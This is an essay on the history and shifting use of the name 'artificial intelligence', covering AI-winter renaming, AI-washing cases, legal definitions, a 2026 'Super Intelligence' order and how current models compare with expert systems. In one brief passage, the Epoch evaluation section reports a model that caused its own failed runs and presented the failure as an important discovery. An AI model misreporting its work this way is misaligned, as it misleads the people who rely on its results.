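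Some researchers had disliked the name "artificial intelligence" from the start. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that his group at RAND and Carnegie Mellon preferred "complex information processing" or "simulation of cognitive processes" (the passage is reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2010). He accepted that "artificial intelligence" was here to stay, and thought it might be easier to cleanse the phrase than to get rid of it.

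### What people wrote in 1992

Better evidence comes from the AI winter itself. In August 1992 Steven Vere, who had written a well-known planning program, asked the readers of a Usenet group on AI for stories of unemployed "AI Winter refugees". *AI Winter Refugees* (Faught, 1992) contains their replies, three of which describe or recommend a change of name.

Patrick Prosser, a British researcher, had funding from a large national telecommunications company. The company no longer used the term "AI" internally, where people took it to mean "pipe dreams", and used "Advanced Information Processing" instead, which is close to the name Simon had preferred. So at least one funder did reject the word, but it was still paying for the research, and the new name was the company's choice rather than Prosser's.

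Tim Menzies of the University of New South Wales gave the bluntest advice. He said people who wanted to make money should read the AI literature but call themselves something like "Advanced Technologies" or "Interactive Software Engineering", because "AI" had "a bad smell". This is the motive in the common story, and he wrote it down in the middle of the slump. But he offered the advice as a note on marketing, in a message that urged academics to work on real users' problems, and he signed it with the address of an AI laboratory. In 2003 he introduced a magazine issue on AI under the title *21st-Century AI: Proud, Not Smug* (Menzies, 2003).

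Bill Park, a specialist in robots and expert systems, wrote that nearly all the firms selling AI tools had burned their old AI signs and put up new ones reading "Software Engineering Systems Sold Here". They did this, he wrote, to keep selling $50,000 packages to large clients. Park was writing satire after fourteen months without a job, so "nearly all" may be an exaggeration, but his description fits the makers of Nexpert, who moved into business rules.

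Other replies suggest the opposite. Lee Erman of Cimflex Teknowledge wrote that his company was selling AI products and working on DARPA AI contracts, and that all four of the original AI companies were still in business. Kenneth Laws, who edited a careers newsletter for AI researchers, reported that the National Science Foundation's AI budget was small but still growing. He knew of no massive cuts at NASA or at the research offices of the Navy and Air Force. DARPA had reduced its neural-network research, he said, but other agencies had made up the difference. He thought jobs were scarce because universities had produced too many graduates. If Laws was right about the budgets, an academic applying to the National Science Foundation had less reason to avoid the term "AI" than a software salesman did.

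Ehud Reiter of Edinburgh complained that some AI researchers won large grants by promising things they knew to be impossible. If he was right, the name "AI" alone probably didn't put funders off.

The people who answered Vere were not a representative sample, and he had asked for hard-luck stories, but all the name changes they described happened in companies. Nobody mentioned retitling a grant proposal, though few people would admit to that in public under their own names.

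### The usual list of substitutes

Histories often list the names that AI researchers supposedly used to disguise their work: informatics, analytics, machine learning, knowledge-based systems, business rules, cognitive systems, intelligent agents and computational intelligence. Several of these names would have done little to hide the connection to AI. In 1995, in the middle of the slump, Rzevski, in *Artificial intelligence in engineering*, counted knowledge-based systems and intelligent agents among the five main paradigms of AI, along with neural networks, genetic algorithms and fuzzy logic.

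Some of the names were also older than the slump, or meant something other than AI. People were already using "knowledge systems" in 1983, while the expert-system boom was still growing. "Informatics" is the ordinary word for computer science in much of Europe, and "analytics" describes a use of data that need not involve AI. A laboratory that adopted one of these names may have been glad to drop "AI", but the name alone is not proof of this.

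### From machine translation to computational linguistics

The Association for Computational Linguistics looks like a clear case of renaming after a funding cut. It began in June 1962 as the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics. Funding for machine translation fell dramatically after the ALPAC report came out in 1966. *Reflections on 20 Years of the ACL* (Walker, 1982) reports that the society took its current name on 24 July 1968.

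Donald Walker, its president that year, tells the story differently in *A Society in Transition* (Walker, 1982). The shorter name was a candidate in 1962. Members approved it in 1963, but the decision was ruled out of order because they had made it at an "unofficial meeting" without amending the constitution. ALPAC did not hold its first meeting until April 1964, so the wish to drop "machine translation" cannot have come from its report.

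Walker's main explanation for the 1968 change is that many, but by no means all, members thought the field had to address "more basic issues first". They had also become interested in other applications, such as searching for documents and analysing literary style. Walker was writing fourteen years later about a change he had presided over, so he might have left out a less flattering reason.

The society's newsletter contains a hint of a financial motive for the new name. In late 1966, the headline of its lead article on the ALPAC report called the potential of language analysis by computer "bright" and said the report urged support for it. ALPAC had recommended money for computational linguistics and seen little case for more machine translation, so members had a financial reason to prefer the new name. Any who were counting on the money were disappointed. Walker recalls that in the years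 that followed, the argument for supporting the subject as a science seemed to frighten the funding agencies.

David Hays's career suggests that the ALPAC report and the name "computational linguistics" had a common origin. Hays led the machine translation group at RAND and coined the name in 1962, according to Hirst (2013). He became the society's second president and was also a member of ALPAC. His group believed that machine translation would not be possible without more research on language, so Hays and others held the view behind both the report and the name before any funding disappeared.

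The society's journal still had "Mechanical Translation" in its title. At the annual meeting in May 1969, members voted overwhelmingly to stop sponsoring it as soon as possible. In *Open letter from the president*, Plath (1970) explained the arrangements for a final volume but did not connect the vote with the title or with funding. He insisted on strict deadlines and refused to pay for late issues, so delays were probably one of the members' complaints.

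In 1982 the society considered calling a planned conference "Applied Computational Linguistics", but Walker says it chose "Applied Natural Language Processing" to attract a broader audience. He joked that once people were listening, they could find out that they had been practising computational linguistics all along.

### Britain's "intelligent knowledge-based systems"

In Britain, the supposed substitute for the term "AI" was "intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS. Sparck Jones (1984), in *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)*, dates the first proposals for an IKBS programme to May 1982, when a subcommittee of the research council made them. The Alvey Committee proposed a larger version that September, and the government endorsed it. The label therefore arrived nine years after Lighthill's 1973 report, when large-scale funding was about to return.

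Lighthill's influence may still explain the choice of words. An article in *Lighthill and Alvey* (1990), a special issue of The Knowledge Engineering Review, recalls that Alvey's officials and their advisers from outside AI launched the programme in "scrupulous avoidance" of the term "artificial intelligence". The article suggests that they may have invented IKBS as a way to support adventurous research. If so, the funders changed the name so that they could fund AI again. They disguised AI themselves, as Prosser's sponsor did later, whereas in the common story researchers disguise it from their funders.

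The new name doesn't seem to have hidden much. *Contemporary Cybernetics* summarises an evaluation of the programme by the consultant Erik Arnold, who called it a big success in reviving the fortunes of "Artificial Intelligence in the UK". The name did cause confusion, though. In a report for managers, the Butler Cox Foundation (1983) wrote that no topic in computing confused them more than intelligent knowledge-based systems.

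According to Haigh, people in the 1980s also often promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial name for AI, though he does not quote anyone giving that reason. The claim is plausible, since a program that configures computers sounds more modest than an artificial mind. But this happened during the boom, when there was no lost funding to replace. The only reason on record from the time comes from an unnamed company researcher at the 1984 panel, who wanted to drop both "AI" and "expert systems" to keep expectations down.

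### What word counts can and cannot show

In the Google chart that Haigh reproduces, "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in English-language texts by 2010 as at its peak, and was still declining. "Expert systems" fell even faster. It should have become more common if researchers had been using it to replace "AI" after the bust, so it was not their substitute. The chart does not cover other possible substitutes.

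The chart also shows how common a phrase is relative to all other words. Suppose a phrase appears 900 times in 100 million words in one year and 600 times in 200 million words in a later year. The number of uses has fallen by a third, but the frequency has fallen by two thirds, from 9 to 3 per million. The frequency fell further because the total amount of text doubled, and much of the new text is about other things.

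Most of the people who wrote these texts were not applying for grants. When a boom ends, journalists and advertisers use its vocabulary less, so the count would fall even if every researcher kept the old name.

### Other reasons to drop the name

Researchers may have stopped writing "AI" because they had become specialists. Someone who spends a career on computer vision has little reason to put "artificial intelligence" in a title. Roger Schank complained that the field had always been fragmented, because laboratories kept their own best students and could not even agree on which topics mattered. In the 1992 discussion, Roberto Desimone of SRI named three conferences on applied AI alone and said there were others for particular subfields.

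Funders encouraged this specialisation. Senator recalls that from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, they tended to support specific applications, such as image understanding and natural language processing, instead of general approaches to AI. Funding therefore influenced the names partly by changing what people worked on. This makes it hard to separate accurate description from renaming for money. If a group called the same program "AI" in one proposal and "image understanding" in the next, both names could have been accurate, and the group could still have chosen the second to get funding.

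Many new names also came with new methods. Around 1990 the fashionable technique was case-based reasoning, which dominated that year's AAAI conference. A garage's expert system would apply rules about batteries and alternators, while a case-based program would look up the most similar car the garage had repaired before and adapt that repair. Calling the case-based program an expert system would have been misleading, because it needs a store of past cases rather than a specialist's rules.

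Work can also lose the AI name because it succeeds, a pattern Gaines called the Michie effect, better known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the best-known version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which was in print by 1980. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields take over AI's successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. Rodney Brooks of MIT observed in 2002 that people who understand how a system works tend to dismiss it as "just computation".

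In *AI Growing Up* (1998), James Allen suggested that people might think a machine that plays excellent chess must be more intelligent than any human, and belittle the program to defend themselves against this threat. The experience of Orville Weyrich, a consultant who took part in the 1992 discussion, points to a more ordinary reason. While moving a client's database to a new computer, he used natural language processing to extract information from a free-text field. The client saw this as a database job, and Weyrich would not have got it without knowing the C programming language and the Unix operating system.

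Under the AI effect, people stop calling a technique AI once it works, whether or not funding has fallen, and users are often the ones who drop the name. If researchers were instead renaming their work to keep their funding, the new names should appear after a cut and extend to techniques that had not yet succeeded. Tesler's remark was in print before the expert-system boom had properly begun, so the winter that followed the boom cannot have caused the attitude behind it.

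In *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008), the AI researcher James Hendler put some of the blame on his own field. He wrote that AI was not heading for another winter, provided researchers took action. He believed researchers had "disowned" successful expert systems. If he was right, academics stopped counting these systems as AI, while the people who built them did not abandon the name.

Some comments from the time support this. In the 1992 discussion, Jacob Cybulski, who worked on software tools in Australia, blamed the slump on the committees of the main AI conferences, which he thought favoured theorists over software engineers. Menzies agreed. But Hendler's argument explains only what happened to successful systems, and most of the expert systems Gill traced had fallen out of use.

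### How to separate the explanations

A study could test these explanations by following the same researchers before and after a funding cut. It could start with everyone who held an AI grant from DARPA or the National Science Foundation in 1986, and collect their proposals and papers for the next ten years. Specialists would read the technical sections, with titles and trade names removed, and judge whether each person's method had changed. Only a new title for an unchanged method would count as a possible renaming.

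DARPA and the National Science Foundation would make a useful comparison, because DARPA cut AI funding deeply after 1987 while the Foundation's AI budget was still growing in 1992. Suppose that "AI" appeared in 60% of proposals to each agency before DARPA's cut, and afterwards in 30% of those to DARPA and 50% of those to the Foundation. A general change of fashion could explain the fall of 10 percentage points common to both. The further 20-point fall at DARPA would be the best estimate of the cut's effect, provided that the two groups of applicants were otherwise similar.

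To isolate the motive, the study should also compare what the same people wrote for different readers in the same year. Researchers who were hiding AI from a funder would avoid the term in proposals but still use it in papers for colleagues, while those who had stopped thinking of their work as AI would avoid it in both. The study should include rejected proposals too, because they could show whether avoiding the term helped.

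Much of the support for the common story comes from statements by Markoff, Haigh and Senator, none of whom followed individual researchers in this way. Senator's counts of conference titles come closest, but they cover different authors each year and don't include proposals.

### How strong is the case?

The evidence for renaming is strongest in business, where people at the time described both the change and the commercial reason for it. It is weaker for academic research. Some researchers probably chose their words with funders in mind, since the stigma was real and changing a title is easy. But the testimony doesn't show how many did so, or whether it helped them get funding.

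Renaming to keep funding is a poor general explanation for the decline of the term "AI". The best-documented name change by a scientific society had support before the funding cut, and the British label came from the funders. Specialisation and new methods would have made the term less common even if budgets had held steady.

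## What happens to the names when the money returns?

When money for AI returns, researchers no longer need to avoid the term, and companies have an incentive to put it on products that barely qualify. It is easier to prove that a company falsely claimed to use AI than that a researcher hid it in a grant proposal, because regulators can compare the company's advertising with the software it ran.

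### A name for a grant proposal

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten researchers to Dartmouth for two months. The foundation gave them $7,500. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 encyclopedia article, the linguist Emily Bender calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term even in this first use. The four men wanted to work on problems as different as programming languages and artificial neurons, and needed a "wrapper" to unite those problems and appeal to the foundation.

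They also wanted to distance themselves from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, which Norbert Wiener of MIT led. McCarthy later confirmed this, saying he thought the cyberneticists' emphasis on feedback was misguided and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

McCarthy also had a scientific reason for the name. He and Shannon had been editing a book of papers under the cautious title *Automata Studies*, and he was disappointed that so few contributors wrote about intelligence. He chose a blunter name so that people would know what he wanted them to work on.

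The proposal linked its topics with a conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender objects that the word "conjecture" let the four avoid defending the idea or defining "intelligence". She is right, but research programmes often start from an unproved idea. This one also came with a list of specific problems, so although the name helped to sell the project, it did not hide what the project involved.

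### New techniques under an old name

In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh writes that people in the 2020s promoted new technologies by "attaching an old name to them". The computer industry usually does the opposite, giving old ideas new names to make them seem exciting. On his web page *AI History Project*, Haigh also finds "very little technical continuity" in what people have called AI since the 1950s.

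According to Haigh, AI in the twentieth century was mostly academic and government-funded, and people wrote the rules that systems followed. In the twenty-first it is mostly commercial and investor-funded, and systems train themselves on large amounts of data. He says both eras share hype, a need for the fastest computers, a loose connection to human thought, and the use of one name for an arbitrary collection of technologies.

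The 1955 Dartmouth proposal listed neural networks as a topic in AI, and AI textbooks dropped them only later. When people began to call neural networks AI again, they were partly restoring the term's original meaning.

Investment returned before the name "artificial intelligence" did. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were soon spending billions of dollars on what most specialists then called machine learning or deep learning. In Google's word counts, "machine learning" rose so steeply in the 2010s that it overtook both "artificial intelligence" and "computer science". In a book published in 2021, the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge still wrote that many machine learning experts would be surprised and possibly irritated to have their work called AI. Haigh thinks this was already false when the book came out. Specialists therefore did not need the name AI to attract the first wave of investment,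 though it may have helped with later ones.

Haigh looks for the explanation in popular culture. "Machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical and unfamiliar, but everyone knows artificial intelligence from films, novels and video games. The name also makes large claims easier to believe. Haigh suggests that if someone warned that large language models would kill everybody, listeners would ask how, whereas anyone who has seen a *Terminator* film can already picture an artificial intelligence doing it.

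This plausibly explains why the name appealed to the public. As an explanation of why specialists adopted it, it has the same weakness as the claim that researchers hid behind other names in the AI winter, because Haigh quotes no one who made the decision. Some of the companies also had no old label to give up. OpenAI called itself an artificial intelligence research company when it started in 2015 because its founders were aiming at machines with general intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who tried to stop people from calling neural networks AI, remembers other people imposing the name.

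### Does the name refer to anything definite?

Bender makes a stronger claim than Haigh, that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply the term to separate systems for predicting the shapes of proteins, playing chess, translating, transcribing speech, recommending products, matching faces and generating text. Using one term for them all suggests that a single system does all these tasks, which creates the illusion of a machine that can learn as flexibly as a person.

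Bender also doubts that anyone can repair the term with a better definition. Most attempts compare the machine with people but don't settle how much of what people do it must be able to do. If one thing that previously only people could do is enough, a pocket calculator once qualified, but if the machine must do everything a person can, hardly any of the systems on Bender's list qualify.

The usual reply is that the word now refers to something real, systems with broad abilities. Guy Zidkia, the head of an AI company, told Newsweek that the industry was moving from specialised algorithms to "increasingly sophisticated and versatile" systems (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Zidkia has a product to sell, but Haigh, who does not, noticed a related change in how people talk. When somebody at his university mentions artificial intelligence,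 they almost certainly mean generative AI, which produces text and images.

How far this answers Bender depends on what one means by "general". She separates three senses:

- A system works on examples that its developers held back during training.
- One type of algorithm can learn from many kinds of data, although each trained system still does a single task.
- A system can learn as flexibly as people do.

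Bender thinks only the last causes serious trouble, and complains that researchers have treated high scores on collections of tests as proof of it. But a large language model fits none of the three well. A single trained system can translate a letter, find a fault in a program and explain a photograph. Bender's description of separate, purpose-built systems fit the AI of 2012 but does not fit these models, whether or not they learn as people do.

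Her argument still holds for the word as companies and officials use it. Businesses commonly call both a program that predicts protein shapes and one that recommends films AI, though neither can do the other's job. A firm that sells a narrow product can therefore benefit from the reputation of much more capable systems without saying anything clearly false.

### European start-ups in 2019

The best-known attempt to measure this kind of over-labelling is *The State of AI 2019*, a report by the London investment firm MMC Ventures. It reviewed the activities, focus and funding of 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries, and in about 40% of them it found no evidence that AI was important to what the company offered. It also reported that start-ups with the AI label raised between 15% and 50% more in a funding round than other technology companies.

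Newspapers overstated this finding when they took it to mean that 40% of Europe's AI start-ups were pretending. Online company directories had often applied the label, so a start-up could be on the list without having called itself an AI company, though it had little reason to ask for a correction. The researchers also looked at firms from outside, so they could have missed machine learning that a firm hadn't described in public. The funding difference doesn't prove that the label itself attracted the money, because AI start-ups may have had more expensive staff or larger markets.

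The figure also reflects conditions in 2019, when a start-up that wanted to use machine learning usually had to collect data and train a model. A company can now add a language model to its product by paying another firm for access, so a test of whether companies use AI at all would exclude far fewer of them. It is harder to tell how much their own work adds to the model they rent.

### What companies claimed and what they used

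Regulators have better evidence about far fewer companies. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first settlements over "AI-washing", the practice of claiming that a product uses AI when it uses little or none. One was with Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto. Delphia had told the public that it fed its clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, into an AI system that helped it choose investments. The SEC found that it had not done so. In 2021 Delphia admitted to SEC examiners that it had not built an algorithm to use the data, but it kept making the claim.

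Delphia paid $225,000. Another adviser, Global Predictions, paid $175,000 after calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", a claim it could not support. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any website with one tap, is a more extreme case. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors by telling them that AI filled in the orders. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud. They alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and that what Nate called AI was hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typing in the purchases by hand.

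Other companies had a real AI product and exaggerated what it could do. Workado sold a program to detect AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said in 2025 that tests on general writing had found it 53% accurate, little better than chance. The developers had trained the underlying model only on academic writing.

These cases show that some firms thought the word "AI" was worth lying for, but they don't show how common such lies are, because regulators choose which firms to pursue. According to prosecutors, Nate's investors were paying for AI, but the company was using a call centre. In 1992, Patrick Prosser reported the opposite situation, in which a telecommunications company was paying for AI research but refused to call it AI.

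### Which systems the law counts as AI

A regulator can punish a false claim about AI without defining the term, because it can check whether the product did what the company promised. But a law that imposes duties on AI systems must specify which systems it covers. The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, did so with a list of techniques that included machine learning, expert systems and other logic-based methods, and statistical methods. Critics objected that it would cover much ordinary software.

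The final Act of 2024 has no such list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The system may adapt after release but does not have to. Inference is the main criterion. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, but includes methods that reason from encoded knowledge.

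In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on where to draw the line. It gave early medical expert systems as an example of AI, and excluded chess programs that search through moves and score positions by a fixed formula, as well as forecasts that merely repeat a past average. The Act does not name fuzzy logic. The table applies the Act and the guidelines to some older systems:

| System | AI under the EU definition? | Reason |
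|---|---|---|
| Mycin | Yes | It draws conclusions from specialists' encoded knowledge |
| LeCun's cheque reader | Yes | It learned from examples |
| Samuel's checkers program | Probably | It adjusted its own scoring formula |
| Chess program with a fixed formula | No | The Commission treats it as a classical rule of thumb |
| Fan controller with two fuzzy rules | Probably not | People wrote both rules, and it only carries them out |
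| Matsushita's washing machine with a neural network | Probably | Engineers trained the network on examples |
| Forecast that repeats last year's average | No | The Commission treats it as a simple prediction |

The difference between Mycin and the fan is small. People wrote all the rules in both, but only Mycin chains them. A fuzzy program that chained its rules to diagnose a disease would probably count as AI, so the use of fuzzy logic does not determine whether a program is AI.

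Simple statistical methods are harder to classify. The guidelines exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, which fit a line or curve to data, on the grounds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. But a bank that uses logistic regression to predict which borrowers will default is using machine learning by the usual definition. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

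The Act's main duties depend on a system's use and are heaviest for purposes such as hiring or lending. A company may therefore want to call the same program AI when talking to investors and ordinary statistics when talking to regulators.

### "Super Intelligence"

The US government has renamed artificial intelligence without changing its definition. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had offered "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence" as alternatives in an online poll, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026).

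The order's stated reason is that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the old term. Trump made the point more simply in December, saying, "It's not artificial, it's super." The order's claim is doubtful as history, because the Dartmouth proposal aimed at machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence.

The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order changes the government's terminology but not the scope of federal law. The order defines Super Intelligence by pointing to the existing statute on AI. That statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers machine-based systems that pursue goals set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. A program that recommends films can meet this definition and therefore count as Super Intelligence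 for federal agencies.

The legal definition may change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition. That made the draft due on 28 November, but only Congress can put it into law.

Agencies have adopted the name unevenly. The State Department extended it to emails, speeches and job titles but kept the old wording in legal texts and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, 2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centres. The Pentagon announced a new project using the old term the day after the order. When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", Giella found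 that half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed had "AI" in their names. None of this necessarily broke the order, which sets no deadline for the change (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026).

This is an unusually clear case of renaming because the order equates the new name with the old one. It also happened at the height of a boom, when nobody needed to hide AI from funders. Trump wanted a grander name for something already popular and has called people who still use the old one "the enemy".

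The change creates a practical problem, because "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Researchers and companies use it for a still-hypothetical machine that would surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. That would stop companies from building such a machine, but under the executive order's definition it would also outlaw the film recommendations. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from the state, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for advanced language models that reach or approach superintelligence in the older sense.

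## How does the present boom compare with that of the 1980s?

By the time the US government renamed AI in 2026, companies were spending far more on it than they ever had on expert systems. Senator cites estimates of about $1 billion for commercial investment in expert systems in 1985, and a Stanford figure of more than $252 billion for corporate investment in AI in 2024. US prices almost tripled between those years, so the increase after inflation was about 85-fold rather than 250-fold. The Stanford figure covers every kind of AI, not only the large language models that now attract most of the attention. These models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word.

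### Who pays, and how much

Most of the new money goes into data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on these buildings and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP. Companies would have built some of them without the boom, but spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. The $1 billion of 1985 was about 0.02% of GDP, so even the extra spending is a share of GDP more than fifty times as large.

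Investment may grow further. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that investment will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railroad, highway or telecommunications booms took.

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh contrasted the government-funded AI of the past with the investor-funded AI of today. That contrast fits the laboratories of the 1960s better than the expert-system boom of the 1980s. In 1985, federal agencies spent $157 million on AI research, less than a sixth of the estimated commercial investment.

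The companies paying for the present boom are different from those that paid in the 1980s. Then, manufacturers such as Digital and General Motors built expert systems for their own use, and small specialist firms sold them tools. Now a handful of AI developers and cloud-computing companies pay for most of the equipment. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies increasingly borrow the money through arrangements that "mask real risk".

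Today's AI developers have customers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that firms producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. By contrast, the expert-system market reached only about a tenth of its forecast size.

### Who uses the systems?

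Companies mostly used expert systems internally, out of public view, whereas anyone can use ChatGPT. Senator cites a finding that 78% of organisations use AI for at least one function. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most American firms use it lightly or not at all. Both can be true, because a company that uses AI only to draft advertisements counts towards the 78%.

Light use would help explain why AI has had little visible effect on productivity. Furman thinks there are signs of a small gain, but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, also find small effects, and attribute most of the recent rise in US productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. They expect large and lasting effects eventually.

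The spending itself has added little to output relative to its size. Furman estimates, using the Federal Reserve's economic model, that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because he assumes that 75% of the extra investment goes on imports, which do not count towards GDP. The accompanying rise in share prices has encouraged people to spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6%.

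Researchers have taken up language models quickly. Senator counted AAAI conference papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The first AAAI conference, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" in the title. The conference is now much larger, so comparing these counts with the 1980 figure exaggerates the difference in researchers' interest. The recent counts are a clearer measure of how fast interest grew, since they are only a year apart.

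Practical applications came later. The 2025 conference for AI systems already in use had nine papers on such systems, and four of them mentioned language models in their titles. These were the first to do so.

### One model for many tasks

Each expert system covered one subject, so XCON could configure computers but not diagnose an infection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single language model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyses scientific data, and builds and tests websites. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier OpenAI model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

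This breadth removes one obstacle that held back expert systems. Customers who bought an empty shell had to supply the knowledge themselves, but a language model has already learned a great deal from text. Senator notes that nobody has checked all this knowledge, so some of it may be wrong. It is also spread across a huge number of numerical weights, which people can hardly examine, whereas a specialist could read Mycin's rules and find the one at fault.

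### The altered puzzles

Haigh doubted in Communications of the ACM that language models could reason, and tested ChatGPT in 2024 with the Monty Hall problem. In the problem, a game show contestant chooses one of three doors, one hiding a car and the other two hiding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the remaining closed door. The first choice is right only a third of the time, so switching wins two thirds of the time.

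ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then changed a word or two to create six versions in which switching would not help. ChatGPT recommended it every time:

| What Haigh changed | Why switching does not help |
|---|---|
| The host offers the open door with the goat | The contestant would certainly get a goat |
| The open door reveals the car | Both closed doors hide goats |
| All three doors hide goats | Every door is the same |
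| One door hides a goat and two hide cars | The host has revealed the only goat |
| The contestant wants a goat | Switching lowers the chance of a goat from two thirds to one third |
| There are only two doors, and the host reveals a goat behind the other one | The contestant already has the car |

Haigh concluded that ChatGPT was "just faking it" by repeating a familiar answer. Its mistakes support that conclusion for these questions, since a careful reader would have noticed that something in them had changed. But the mistakes are evidence about the ChatGPT of 2024, and later models are very different. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the gaps in Anthropic's newest model are no longer about "simple errors or hallucinations", though it still falls well behind people in some areas.

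Current models can do more than repeat familiar answers, though they don't always match experts on new problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Astra won 98% of its runs at the card game Slay the Spire on the basic setting. That game is almost ten years old, so the model had probably learned a lot about it from text. Researchers therefore also tested Astra on the sequel, which came out in 2026 and about which little had been written. It won 35% of its runs on the hardest setting, while the best human players win about 95%.

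### New mathematics

The clearest evidence against Haigh's view comes from mathematics, where models have proved theorems nobody had proved before. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of them came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

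One of OpenAI's proofs that autumn showed that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the forces inside atomic nuclei, exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. Proving this is one of the two parts of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof and published its conclusions in November as *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

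A computer had already verified the proof, so the committee had to decide whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

Expert systems produced nothing comparable. They could apply specialists' knowledge to new cases, as Prospector did in the search for metal deposits. But the knowledge came from the specialists, and a program with a few thousand of their rules had no way to settle a question they had been unable to answer for decades.

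### How well do the models do ordinary work?

A model that can prove a famous theorem may still do ordinary office work poorly. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested this by giving six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without help.

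*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. A task was acceptable only if it met all of its requirements, so 65% is not the share of work that Epoch could hand over. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer as a result. It then presented this as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

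Epoch had left out one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The omission made the average score lower than it would have been for Epoch's work as a whole. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models did not meet the employee standard either. Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, but they require judgment and background knowledge that many tests omit.

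The models are improving quickly on a broader test, the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges count a result as a success only if it is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher figure, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

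Language models also fail differently from expert systems, which became unreliable at the edge of their rules. It is harder to predict where a language model will fail. In the freelance test, projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. The models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

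### What upkeep costs

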